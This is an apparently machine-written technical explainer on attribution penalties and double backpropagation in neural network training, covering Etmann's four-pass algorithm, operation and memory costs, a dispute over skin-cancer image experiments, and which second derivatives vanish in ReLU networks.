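# Differentiating through attributions during training and the cost of double backpropagation

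## Attribution penalties and the derivative they require

An attribution penalty is an extra term in a neural network's training loss that depends on how much each input feature contributes to the network's output. Lowering the penalty makes the network rely less on chosen features or spread its reliance across them in a chosen way. Researchers mostly use such penalties on models that reach correct answers in a way that will fail outside the training data. They usually measure a feature's contribution with gradients, so training with the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, a computation called double backpropagation.

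A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is a list of numerical input features, such as the pixels of an image, and θ contains the parameters (the weights and biases that training adjusts). Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and passes the result h through a fixed nonlinear function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(h) = max(0, h). The last layer of a classifier computes a score sₖ, called a logit, for each of K classes, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

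The loss L measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. For classifiers it is normally the cross-entropy, which for one example is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ, where the learning rate η sets the step size. Backpropagation computes the derivatives in two passes. The forward pass computes the output and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass then starts at the loss and multiplies by each layer's local derivative, from the last layer to the first. The derivative for a weight is the backward signal at the unit it feeds times the activation it multiplied in the forward pass. Continuing the backward pass through the first layer to the input features gives the derivative with respect to the input.

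### Attributions in the loss

An attribution is a number per input feature saying how much that feature contributed to a model's output on one input. The simplest is the input gradient, ∂f/∂xⱼ for feature j: where it is large, a small change in the feature moves the output a lot. (Other attributions, such as integrated gradients, average input gradients over many points.) Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, wrote the training problem in a form that covers nearly all work on the subject:

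minimize over θ:  L(θ; X, y) + λ Ω(Φ(θ, X))

Here X holds the training inputs and y their labels. Φ is the table of attributions, with a row for each example and a column for each feature. Ω is any differentiable function that maps the table to a single number, and λ sets its weight relative to the task loss. For images, Erion and colleagues defined Ω as the sum of absolute differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth attribution maps. For gene expression data, they penalized differences between the average attributions of related genes. An ordinary regularizer such as weight decay, the sum of squared parameters, would take the same place in the formula but depends only on the parameters, whereas Φ also depends on the inputs.

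The first modern instance is older than this general form. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, started from the observation that a dataset often admits several accurate rules, some of them wrong. One of their examples is a model of pneumonia patients that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk, because the asthmatics in the records had received better care. Their remedy needs a mask A, with Aₙⱼ = 1 where a person has marked feature j as irrelevant to example n and 0 elsewhere. The loss is

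L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log pₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

where yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class of example n and 0 for the others. The first term is cross-entropy and the last is weight decay. The middle term takes the log-probabilities, sums them over the classes, differentiates the sum with respect to each marked feature and squares the result. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant features and left the relevant ones alone, since even a relevant feature should have a small gradient far from the decision boundary and nobody knows in advance how large it ought to be.

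Their clearest test is Decoy MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits with a small gray square in a random corner of each image. The square's shade reveals the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. A network with two hidden layers reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test set. With the penalty applied to the square's pixels, test accuracy rose to about 96%, which is what the same architecture reaches on ordinary MNIST. In a second test, they appended four measurements of iris flowers to a breast cancer dataset. The unpenalized network scored 92% with the flower features in the test set and 81% without them, while the penalized network scored about the same either way.

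These are small networks, and the researchers had planted the confounds themselves, so they knew exactly where to put the mask. Masking only some of the examples can also work, at least on a toy problem. On a set of 5-by-5 colour images that could be classified by either of two equally valid rules, annotating 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, provided that every training batch included annotated examples. λ₁ is hard to set because validation data usually contain the same confound as the training data, so they can't be used to check whether the penalty worked. Ross and colleagues recommended raising λ₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy have similar magnitudes, which in most of their experiments meant λ₁ = 1000.

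If the mask marks every feature, the penalty discourages large input gradients for all of them. That idea dates from 1992, when Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun penalized the squared input gradient of the loss to improve generalization and named the procedure double backpropagation.

### Logit gradients and loss gradients

"The input gradient" leaves open which output one differentiates. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, separate logit gradients, ∇ₓsₖ, from loss gradients, ∇ₓL. (∇ₓ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to all the input features.) For cross-entropy the two obey a simple relation, which Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Disciminative Models*, derive:

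∇ₓL = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇ₓsₖ

The loss gradient is a sum of the logit gradients weighted by the classifier's errors. As the fit improves, the errors approach zero, and so does a penalty on the loss gradient, whatever features the model uses. If a two-class model has a single logit whose slope on some feature is 2, a penalty on the squared logit gradient is 4 however well the model fits. The squared loss gradient is 1 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, and (0.01 × 2)² = 0.0004 when it gives 0.99.

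Varga and colleagues found that penalties on logits were much less sensitive to the choice of λ. With 200 training images per class from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their networks averaged 55.6% accuracy without a gradient penalty, 57.5% with a loss-gradient penalty and 59.2% with a penalty on a random combination of the logit gradients. This is decent evidence that logit penalties are easier to tune, but weaker evidence that either target is better in general, because accuracy varied by about two points between runs and the loss-gradient penalty came out slightly ahead on MNIST. These comparisons also measure accuracy, which a penalty can improve without removing a network's reliance on any particular feature.

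Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same function q(x) to every logit adds ∇ₓq to each logit's gradient but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that a single logit's gradient may therefore contain little information about how a classifier discriminates between classes. If training penalizes only one logit's gradient, the network can flatten that logit along a forbidden feature by shifting all the logits together, and still use the feature to choose between classes. Penalizing the gradients of all the logits prevents this, since logits that are all flat along a feature have flat differences too.

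The sum of log-probabilities in the 2017 penalty is a third target. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, call its gradient "certainty sensitivity" because, up to a constant factor, it is the gradient of the cross-entropy between the predictions and a uniform distribution over the classes. In terms of the logits, this gradient is Σₖ (1 − K pₖ) ∇ₓsₖ. The weights sum to zero, so a shift common to all logits does not change it. At a perfect fit, the weight is 1 − K for the correct class and 1 for each of the others, so the penalty can stay large after the model has learned the labels. The penalty is zero where the model gives every class the same probability.

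*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a linear model with squared loss, a loss-gradient penalty is zero at every exact fit, including one that relies only on the unwanted feature. The argument is sound, but it attributes this penalty to the 2017 paper, which uses a sum over all the classes that does not have this defect.

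### The mixed second derivative

Gradient descent on the penalized objective needs the derivative of every term with respect to the parameters. Suppose the penalty is the square of one input gradient, P = (∂f/∂xⱼ)². By the chain rule,

∂P/∂θᵢ = 2 · ∂f/∂xⱼ · ∂²f/∂θᵢ∂xⱼ

The last factor is the mixed second derivative, taken once with respect to an input and once with respect to a parameter. It is the rate at which the attribution to feature j changes with parameter i. A more complicated Ω changes the factors in front of it, and an attribution built from several input gradients needs several such terms.

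Training with a penalty on the input gradient uses the mixed derivative of f with respect to the weights and the inputs. It does not use the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, because the inputs are data and stay fixed during training. A linear model f = w·x + b shows the difference. Its slope is the same at every input, so its input Hessian is zero. But its slope on feature j is wⱼ, so the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂wⱼ∂xⱼ equals 1 and the penalty can still train the weight. If the penalty is the squared slope summed over all features, it equals Σⱼ wⱼ², which is ordinary weight decay.

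A different family of methods uses the input Hessian to penalize the curvature of the learned function. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, traces these methods to work by Christopher Bishop in 1993 and gives the main objection to them, which is that evaluating the second derivatives multiplies the computation by the number of input features. That number exceeds 150,000 for ImageNet photographs. The full table of mixed derivatives would also be enormous, with a row for each feature and a column for each parameter. But the update needs only the product of that table and a vector, and as Fel and colleagues point out, automatic differentiation computes this product in a second backward pass without forming the table.

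Other penalties act on the gradient with respect to the parameters instead of the input. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, add μ‖∂L/∂θ‖² to the loss, where μ is the penalty's weight and ∂L/∂θ is the gradient that gradient descent follows. Differentiating this term brings in the parameter Hessian, ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. The penalty is meant to steer training toward flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm, and it doesn't directly constrain which input features the model uses. Both kinds of penalty are called "gradient regularization". Varga and colleagues use the term for input gradients, while Barrett and Dherin use it for parameter gradients and note the difference from Drucker and Le Cun. However, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) links the stability of gradient attributions under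 small input changes to curvature in the parameters, whereas earlier work looked at curvature in the inputs.

### A network with two inputs

All of these quantities fit into a network small enough to differentiate by hand. It has two input features and a single ReLU unit:

f = relu(h),  h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2, b = 0 and the input x = (1, −0.4). Then h = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and since h is positive the output f is also 0.2.

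The slope of relu(h), called the unit's gate, is 1 (open) where h is positive and 0 (closed) where h is negative. An open gate passes the signal on in both the forward and backward passes, and a closed one blocks it. The slope is undefined at h = 0, where software usually sets it to 0. Here the gate is open, so the input gradient is (w₁, w₂) = (1, 2). If x₂ had been −0.6, h would have been −0.2, and the closed gate would have made the output and both components of the input gradient zero.

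Suppose the network should not use x₂. The attribution to x₂ is the slope 2, and the penalty is its square, 4. While the gate stays open, the slope on x₂ equals w₂, so the mixed second derivative of f, with respect to x₂ and w₂, is 1. The second derivative of f in x₂ is 0 because f is linear in x₂ on this side of the kink. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) makes the same point for ReLU networks of any depth: away from the kinks, the slope of a logit is constant in the input but still varies with the weights, so gradient descent can change it.

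By the chain rule, the derivative of the penalty with respect to w₂ is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. One gradient descent step on the penalty alone, with a learning rate of 0.1, lowers w₂ from 2 to 1.6 and the penalty from 4 to 2.56. Because x₂ is negative, the same step raises both h and the output from 0.2 to 0.36.

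## How double backpropagation works and what it costs

Double backpropagation was first used for character recognition. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, wanted a network whose output would change little when its input changed a little, so they added to the loss a function of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, reported significant gains on several architectures and test sets, especially for architectures that already did very well with ordinary backpropagation. The networks trained this way also had smaller weights, which kept their units in the nearly linear part of their range more of the time.

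Weight decay also shrinks weights, and it takes much less computation because it needs no input gradient. In a linear model it amounts to the same penalty. In *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights* (1999), Flake and Pearlmutter pointed out that this equivalence does not hold in nonlinear networks, where large weights do not always produce large derivatives. Controlling the derivatives directly requires differentiating them with respect to the weights.

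The forward pass of an L-layer network takes L steps from the input to the output, and the backward pass takes L more steps to the input gradient. Double backpropagation treats the two passes as a single network, twice as deep, whose output is the input gradient, an idea Etmann traces back to Drucker and Le Cun. An attribution penalty is then an ordinary loss on that output, so backpropagation through all 2L steps gives its derivative with respect to every parameter.

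Each weight matrix occurs twice in this longer network, once in each half, so each weight's derivative has a contribution from both places. The backward half also multiplies by the slopes of the activation functions, which depend on values from the forward half, so connections run from the forward half to the backward half. Drucker and Le Cun derived the formulas for networks with a single hidden layer. Etmann's rules hold for any depth, and for convolutional as well as fully connected layers.

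### The four passes

Layer j multiplies the previous layer's activations aⱼ₋₁ by a weight matrix Wⱼ, adds the biases bⱼ, and applies an activation function g to each entry of the result hⱼ. The input is a₀ = x. The last layer has no activation function, so its outputs are the logits.

The backward pass starts from a vector v at the output. If v is 1 for class k and 0 for the other classes, the pass ends with the input gradient of logit k. If v = p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the label vector, it ends with the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Call this input gradient u₀, and let the penalty be P = ‖u₀‖², the sum of its squared entries. Etmann's algorithm then consists of four passes (⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and ᵀ transposes a matrix):

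| Pass | Order of layers | Computation at layer j |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | first to last | hⱼ = Wⱼaⱼ₋₁ + bⱼ, aⱼ = g(hⱼ) |
| Backward | last to first | δⱼ = g′(hⱼ) ⊙ uⱼ, uⱼ₋₁ = Wⱼᵀδⱼ |
| Backward-backward | first to last | rⱼ = Wⱼqⱼ₋₁, qⱼ = g′(hⱼ) ⊙ rⱼ |
| Forward-backward | last to first | eⱼ = g″(hⱼ) ⊙ rⱼ ⊙ uⱼ + g′(hⱼ) ⊙ cⱼ, cⱼ₋₁ = Wⱼᵀeⱼ |

The forward and backward passes are ordinary backpropagation, continued as far as the input. The backward-backward pass propagates the derivative of the penalty P through the backward pass, starting from its derivative with respect to u₀, q₀ = 2u₀. It runs from the input to the output, the reverse of the backward pass, so it resembles another forward pass, but without biases and with multiplication by the slope g′(hⱼ) in place of the activation function.

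The forward-backward pass goes back through the original forward pass. Its vectors eⱼ and cⱼ are the derivatives of P with respect to hⱼ and aⱼ. The g″ term arises because hⱼ sets the slope g′(hⱼ) that the backward pass multiplied by, and the cⱼ term arises because hⱼ also affects every later layer.

The gradient for the weights has one part for each place where Wⱼ occurs:

∂P/∂Wⱼ = δⱼ qⱼ₋₁ᵀ + eⱼ aⱼ₋₁ᵀ,  ∂P/∂bⱼ = eⱼ

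The first product comes from the use of Wⱼ in the backward pass and the second from its use in the forward pass. Ordinary backpropagation has only one such product, δⱼ aⱼ₋₁ᵀ.

The starting value of e at the output layer depends on what is penalized. For a logit gradient, e starts at 0 because v is constant. For the loss gradient, v = p − y depends on the logits, so e starts at p ⊙ r − (p · r) p, where r is the output layer's vector from the backward-backward pass.

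A network with one input and one hidden unit is enough to check the rules by hand. Let f = w₂ g(w₁x) with the activation function g(h) = h², which is unusual but has simple derivatives, g′(h) = 2h and g″(h) = 2. Take x = 0.5, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3.

- Forward: h₁ = 0.5, a₁ = 0.25 and f = 0.75.
- Backward: u₁ = 3, δ₁ = 1 × 3 = 3 and u₀ = 3. The slope of f is 3 and the penalty is 9.
- Backward-backward: q₀ = 6, r₁ = 6 and q₁ = 6.
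- Forward-backward: the output layer contributes 0, so e₁ = 2 × 6 × 3 = 36.

The derivative of the penalty with respect to w₁ is δ₁q₀ + e₁x = 18 + 18 = 36, and for w₂ it is 1 × q₁ = 6. Differentiating the penalty directly gives the same numbers, since the slope is 2w₂w₁²x and its square is 4w₂²w₁⁴x². Half of the derivative for w₁ arises because w₁ is a factor in the slope. The other half arises because changing w₁ moves h₁ to a point where the activation function has a different steepness. A ReLU network would lack this second half because its slopes are constant between the kinks.

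### Second derivatives without a matrix of them

By the chain rule, the parameter gradient of P is Mᵀq₀, where M is the table of mixed second derivatives. For a photograph with 150,000 input values and a network with 10 million parameters, M would have 1.5 trillion entries and fill about 6 terabytes.

The four passes avoid building M by taking a dot product before differentiating with respect to the parameters. With q₀ held fixed, its dot product with the input gradient, q₀ · u₀, is a single number whose derivative with respect to the parameters is exactly Mᵀq₀. Backpropagation can differentiate a single number with respect to millions of parameters in one sweep. Building M first and multiplying afterwards would take a separate sweep for each of the 150,000 input values.

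The best-known result of this kind concerns the parameter Hessian H. Storing H for a large network is hard, but most uses of it only need its product with some vector v. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, started from the fact that Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v:

Hv = d/dr ∇E(w + rv), taken at r = 0

Here E is the loss and w is the vector of weights. Pearlmutter applied the derivative d/dr to every line of the backpropagation procedure, which gives a second set of equations, about as long as the first, for computing Hv exactly. The time and memory required grow in proportion to the number of weights, n, whereas multiplying by a stored Hessian takes time proportional to n². Paul Werbos had derived the same algorithm in 1988 by backpropagating through the number v · ∇E. Double backpropagation uses Werbos's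 approach, but its inner gradient is with respect to the input rather than the weights.

Flake and Pearlmutter connected the two by differentiating the backpropagation equations along a chosen direction in input space instead of weight space. This also explains the third pass in the table, where rⱼ is the rate at which hⱼ changes as the input moves in the direction q₀. Their algorithm, J-prop, handles penalties that pull Jᵀu or Jv toward a target, where J is the Jacobian and u and v are vectors chosen by the user. Double backpropagation is a special case of J-prop, which takes a constant multiple of the time needed to compute a normal gradient.

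For their demonstration, they trained a network with ten hidden units on 100 points, giving it the slope of an unknown function but not the function's values. After about 100 iterations, the network's slope matched the true one very closely. Its output did not match the function, as expected, because a slope determines a function only up to a constant. The result also shows that training can directly shape a derivative when the loss contains one.

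### The computation in PyTorch

Automatic differentiation libraries derive all four passes from the code of the forward pass. In PyTorch, the most common of these libraries in research, a penalty on the loss gradient takes five lines:

```python
x.requires_grad_(True)
losses = F.cross_entropy(model(x), y, reduction="none")
(g,) = torch.autograd.grad(losses.sum(), x, create_graph=True)
penalty = (mask * g).pow(2).flatten(1).sum(dim=1)
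(losses + lam * penalty).mean().backward()
```

The first line makes PyTorch track derivatives with respect to the input, which it normally skips. The second runs the forward pass. The third runs the backward pass to the input, and `create_graph=True` makes PyTorch record that pass as it would a forward computation. The fourth squares the gradient on the masked features and sums the squares for each example. The call to `backward()` then performs the backward-backward and forward-backward passes, along with the task loss's backward pass. Penalizing a logit gradient requires summing a column of logits in the third line instead of the losses.

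Without `create_graph=True`, the third line discards the record of the forward pass and the last line fails with an error. Using `retain_graph=True` instead prevents the error by keeping that record, but it treats `g` as a constant, so the code computes a penalty that has no effect on the weights.

Summing the losses in the third line is safe as long as each example's loss depends only on its own input. Batch normalization breaks this condition because it rescales activations using statistics of the whole batch. Averaging the losses would divide every input gradient by the batch size, so with batches of 128 the squared penalty would be 16,384 times weaker. If dropout, which switches off random units during training, stays on, the penalty applies to the attributions of a randomly thinned network. Erion and colleagues switched it off for the attribution step in their MNIST experiments.

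Double backpropagation also needs an implemented derivative for the backward step of every operation in the model. PyTorch provides one for all common layers, but not for some fast fused operations, including some attention kernels.

### Counting the operations

A typical network spends most of its time on large linear operations, which multiply by Wⱼ in the forward pass and by Wⱼᵀ in the backward pass. Etmann measures computation by counting these operations. For a network with L linear layers, an ordinary training step takes 2L − 1 of them, with L in the forward pass and L − 1 in the backward pass, because the gradient doesn't need to be propagated through the first layer to the input.

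With a penalty on the loss gradient, the forward, backward and backward-backward passes take L operations each and the forward-backward pass takes L − 1, for a total of 4L − 1. The task loss adds no operations, because its weight gradients reuse the vectors δⱼ from the backward pass. If the penalty is on another gradient, such as a logit's, the backward pass computes those vectors for the logit instead of the loss. The task loss then needs its own backward pass, which adds L − 1 operations and brings the total to 5L − 2.

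For a network of 50 layers, these formulas give 99 operations without a penalty, 199 with a penalty on the loss gradient and 248 in the general case. The penalized step therefore takes 2 to 2.5 times as many operations as the ordinary one.

The general figure is somewhat pessimistic for code like the five lines above. A single call to `backward()` on the sum of loss and penalty adds the two signals at each layer before multiplying by Wⱼᵀ, so the forward-backward pass and the task loss's backward pass become one. This brings the total down to 4L − 1 for any single input gradient taken at the training input. (PyTorch does one more multiplication, because it also carries the signal through the first layer to `x`, where nobody uses it.)

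Etmann's counts omit the products that form the weight gradients, such as δⱼaⱼ₋₁ᵀ, which are as large as the others. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (Karakida, Takase and colleagues, 2022) includes them. By its reasoning, differentiating a loss adds two matrix products for each one used to compute it, one for each factor. In an L-layer network, computing an ordinary loss takes L products, so a training step takes about 3L. Computing a loss that includes an input gradient takes 2L, so the step takes about 6L. For 50 layers, the exact totals are 149 and 299, a ratio of about 2.

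Penalties on the gradient with respect to the parameters, which Karakida and colleagues studied, require more computation. These penalties include the weight gradients, which adds L products to the computation that must be differentiated and brings the step to about 9L products.

Actual running times are less favourable. Karakida and colleagues timed the parameter-gradient penalty on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, using fully connected networks and residual networks of 18 to 152 layers. The time per epoch grew almost linearly with depth, as expected from the counts. Double backpropagation should have taken 1.5 times as long as a finite-difference approximation, which needs about 6L products, but in the residual networks it took more than twice as long. The test did not involve input gradients, but it suggests that the counts are not a reliable guide to running time. They leave out memory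 reads and writes and all entry-by-entry operations, and they treat layers of very different sizes as equal.

Training takes less computation when only some examples have masks, because an example with no marked features has a penalty of zero and can skip the extra passes. If a quarter of the examples in each batch have masks, the 50-layer network averages 99 + 100/4 = 124 operations per example instead of 199.

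### Penalties on every class

Some penalties involve the gradients of all the outputs at once. The most common is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which is the sum of the squares of all its entries:

‖J‖² = Σₖ ‖∇ₓfₖ‖², summed over the C classes

Each backward pass starts from a single vector v, so this penalty needs C backward passes and C more passes to differentiate through them, but only one forward pass. For a network with L layers and C classes, Etmann counts L + C(3L − 1) operations in a straightforward implementation, excluding the task loss. With 50 layers, that is 1,540 operations for 10 classes and 149,050 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

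For ReLU networks, Etmann gives an algorithm that runs the forward-backward pass once instead of C times. In these networks g″ is zero away from the kinks, so the recursion for eⱼ is linear. Running it once on the sum of the C starting vectors at the output layer therefore gives the same result as running it on each vector and adding the results. The total falls to 2L − 1 + 2CL operations, which is 1,099 for 10 classes (a 29% saving) and 100,099 for 1,000 classes (a 33% saving).

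The saving is also possible with smooth activation functions. The terms g″(hⱼ) ⊙ rⱼ ⊙ uⱼ then don't vanish as they do with ReLU, but one can sum them over the classes too, which requires storing one running sum per layer. PyTorch merges the C passes automatically if the user adds up the C penalties and calls `backward()` once, but it then has to keep the records of all C backward passes at the same time. Etmann's version processes the classes one at a time and deletes what it no longer needs, so its memory use stays close to that of a single double backpropagation.

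Even with the saving, the amount of computation is proportional to C. The usual way to avoid this is to penalize ‖Jᵀv‖² for a random vector v of length 1, which takes one backward pass whatever the number of classes. Etmann describes this as a rough estimate of the Jacobian's largest stretching factor. It also estimates the full penalty, since the average of ‖Jᵀv‖² over all directions v is ‖J‖²/C. However, the random choice of v adds noise to each training step. Varga and colleagues used a penalty of this type, based on a random combination of logit gradients, with some success.

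### Memory

A training step must store whatever its later passes will use. In an ordinary ReLU network, this means the activations aⱼ of every layer for every example in the batch, because the backward pass uses them to compute the weight gradients and to determine which ReLUs are active. The program can overwrite each δⱼ from the backward pass once it has used it to compute that layer's weight gradient and the δ for the layer below.

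Double backpropagation has to keep every δⱼ in memory, along with every aⱼ, instead of discarding it after use. This is because the weight gradient contains the product δⱼqⱼ₋₁ᵀ, and qⱼ₋₁ becomes available only in the third pass, after the backward pass has reached the input. If the activations of a 50-layer network take 100 megabytes per layer, the stored values grow from 5 gigabytes to 10. A smooth activation function requires more memory in absolute terms, since the program also has to keep hⱼ and uⱼ, but ordinary training with such a function already stores hⱼ, so the factor is again about two. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) puts the increase at more than double even for the simplest gradient-based penalties. The parameters and the optimizer's variables do not grow, so total memory grows proportionally less for networks with many weights and few activations.

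If memory runs out, training must use either smaller batches or more computation. Processing several small batches in turn and adding up their gradients before updating the weights gives the same step as one large batch, as long as no layer mixes examples.

Gradient checkpointing uses less memory within a single batch but requires more computation. The program stores the activations of only a few layers, called checkpoints, and recomputes the rest from the nearest checkpoint when it needs them. With 49 layers split into 7 segments of 7, it stores 7 checkpoints plus the activations of the 7 layers in the current segment, for a total of 14 sets of activations instead of 49. In ordinary training, the recomputation requires one more forward pass, which is at most L operations.

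Checkpointing trades computation for memory less favorably in double backpropagation, because each of the three later passes needs the gates. A program that never holds more than one segment of a ReLU network in full has to recompute the activations for the backward, backward-backward and forward-backward passes. For the backward-backward pass, it also has to recompute the vectors δⱼ from checkpoints saved during the first backward pass. This adds as many as 4L operations to the original 4L − 1, so a 50-layer network goes from 199 to as many as 399. Storing the gates separately, at one bit each, would avoid part of this recomputation.

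Checkpointing the model's layers reduces how much the forward pass stores, but with `create_graph=True` the first backward pass also stores a computation graph. Unless the program checkpoints that graph too, much of the memory saving is lost.

### A dispute over a skin-cancer dataset

The best-known argument about these computational demands concerns skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 of them, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign images show a coloured patch on the skin next to the lesion, and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can learn to treat a patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. Rieger and colleagues located the patches with an image-segmentation algorithm and penalized the network for relying on them.

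Contextual decomposition computes attributions without input gradients. It splits each layer's output into a part that comes from a chosen group of features and a part that comes from everything else. The two parts always add up to the layer's output, and at the last layer the first part is the group's attribution. The forward pass computes this attribution, so one ordinary backward pass can differentiate it.

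Rieger and colleagues described this as often orders of magnitude faster and more memory-efficient than recent gradient-based methods. But on Decoy MNIST, the digits with a telltale gray square, they found that their method's running time and memory use were similar to those of existing methods. The advantage appeared when they froze the early layers of a network. A gradient penalty puts a condition on derivatives, as a differential equation does, but training never has to solve one, and the four passes described above compute the exact parameter gradient. Rieger and colleagues therefore went too far in arguing that an exact treatment of gradient penalties involves a differential equation and is often intractable.

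For the skin images, they used a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet, froze its 13 convolutional layers, and trained only the 3 fully connected ones. For comparison they ran the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, but memory limited them to batches of 16, and the loss diverged at learning rates above 10⁻⁵. They left out expected gradients, Erion and colleagues' attribution method, citing "its prohibitively slow training and large memory requirements".

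On test images without patches, the network trained with the gradient penalty had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.87 without any penalty and 0.89 with contextual decomposition. (The AUC is the probability that the network gives a random malignant image a higher score than a random benign one.) Rieger and colleagues concluded that penalizing gradients impedes the learning of relevant features. But they noted that the memory limit had ruled out a wider search over training settings, so the poor result could be due to the settings as much as the penalty.

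Erion and colleagues replied with their own measurements. They downloaded the data and the published code, and timed each method on the full VGG-16 with no frozen layers, on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti. They used batches of 4 images because larger batches did not fit in memory with contextual decomposition, although they did with both gradient-based methods. All three methods were slower than training without a penalty. Contextual decomposition was the slowest and used the most memory, while expected gradients and the plain gradient penalty took nearly the same time and memory. They were this close because expected gradients was estimated from one random sample per image, so each step needed only one input gradient. Erion and colleagues suspected that Rieger and colleagues might have used many more samples.

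They traced the rest of the gap to the frozen layers. If the convolutional layers never change, their outputs for a given image and the decomposition of those outputs don't change either, so a program can compute both once and store them. Each training step then involves only the last three layers.

A penalty on pixel gradients can't use this shortcut. The gradient has to pass from the output through all 16 layers to reach the pixels, and it changes at every step because it starts in layers that are still being trained. In Etmann's units, ordinary fine-tuning on stored features takes 3 operations forward and 2 back. The gradient penalty takes 16 each for the forward, backward and backward-backward passes and 2 for the forward-backward pass, for a total of 50, or ten times as many. When the whole network trains, ordinary training takes 31 operations and the gradient penalty takes 63. Contextual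 decomposition has no such advantage in that case, because it carries two parts through every layer and so also roughly doubles the work.

Erion and colleagues called the original comparison an implementation error, but the numbers differ mostly because the two groups tested different tasks. Rieger and colleagues stated that they had frozen the early layers, and for that task their method does use fewer computational resources. However, they wrongly presented the difference as a general property of gradient-based attributions. In their reply, Erion and colleagues tested a setting in which precomputation cannot help. Each group compared its own method with a rival's, and no independent group has established how large either method's advantage is.

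Erion and colleagues conceded that contextual decomposition will probably be faster when a user wants attributions for only a few groups of features, tunes only part of the network, and has an architecture with known decomposition rules. Each group needs its own pass through the network. One backward pass gives the gradient for every input value, but attributing each input value of a standard VGG-16 image separately would take 150,528 decompositions per training step.

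## Which second derivatives vanish in a ReLU network

A penalty on input gradients can train a ReLU network, even though the second derivative of ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. Training with a gradient penalty requires second derivatives, but a network has several kinds, and most of what an attribution penalty needs does not vanish in a ReLU network. Unlu and Aitchison (2021), in *Variational Laplace for Bayesian neural networks*, ruled out ReLU for a penalty on squared parameter gradients because of its "pathological second derivatives" and used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, instead.

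### Derivatives with the gates fixed

Take an input at which no unit's h is exactly zero. Small changes to the input or the parameters then leave every gate as it is, and each ReLU layer just multiplies by a diagonal matrix Dⱼ, with a 1 for every open gate and a 0 for every closed one. In a network with three layers, the input gradient of a logit s is

∇ₓs = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ w₃

where w₃ holds the last layer's weights for that logit. The input x does not appear in this product, so differentiating again with respect to x gives zero. This is the input Hessian, and for methods that use it the objection is correct. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, note that earlier methods for detecting interactions between features from the Hessian find none in a ReLU network. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, penalized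 the squared entries of the input Hessian to make attributions harder to manipulate. On the logits of a ReLU network, automatic differentiation would return zero for that penalty whatever the weights were, and training would have nothing to minimize.

An attribution penalty differentiates ∇ₓs with respect to the parameters instead, and the weights do appear in the product. Etmann describes the slope as locally affine in each weight matrix, meaning that it changes linearly as one matrix varies and the others stay fixed, and locally constant in the biases. The biases do not appear in the product, so they affect the slope only by determining which gates are open.

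In a plain chain of layers like this one, a simple scaling argument shows that the weights always receive a signal. Multiplying any one weight matrix by 1.01 multiplies the slope by 1.01 and the squared slope by about 1.02, as long as no gate changes. In general, for a squared logit-gradient penalty P and any layer j,

Σ (Wⱼ ⊙ ∂P/∂Wⱼ) = 2P

where the sum runs over all entries of the matrix. If the penalty is not already zero, the right-hand side is positive, so every weight matrix in the network has a nonzero gradient.

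| Second derivative of a logit | Value away from the kinks | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Twice in the input (input Hessian) | zero | curvature penalties, interaction measures |
| Once in the input, once in the weights | generally nonzero | attribution penalties |
| Once in the input, once in the biases | zero | attribution penalties |
| Twice in the parameters (parameter Hessian) | zero within a layer, generally nonzero between layers | penalties on parameter gradients |

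In the four passes of double backpropagation, ReLU removes the g″ term, and a logit penalty starts the forward-backward pass at zero. Every bias gradient eⱼ is therefore zero, and only the product δⱼqⱼ₋₁ᵀ remains for the weights. Etmann notes that a program can then skip the forward-backward pass, which lowers the count for a full training step from 5L − 2 to 4L − 1.

### Shrinking weights and switching units off

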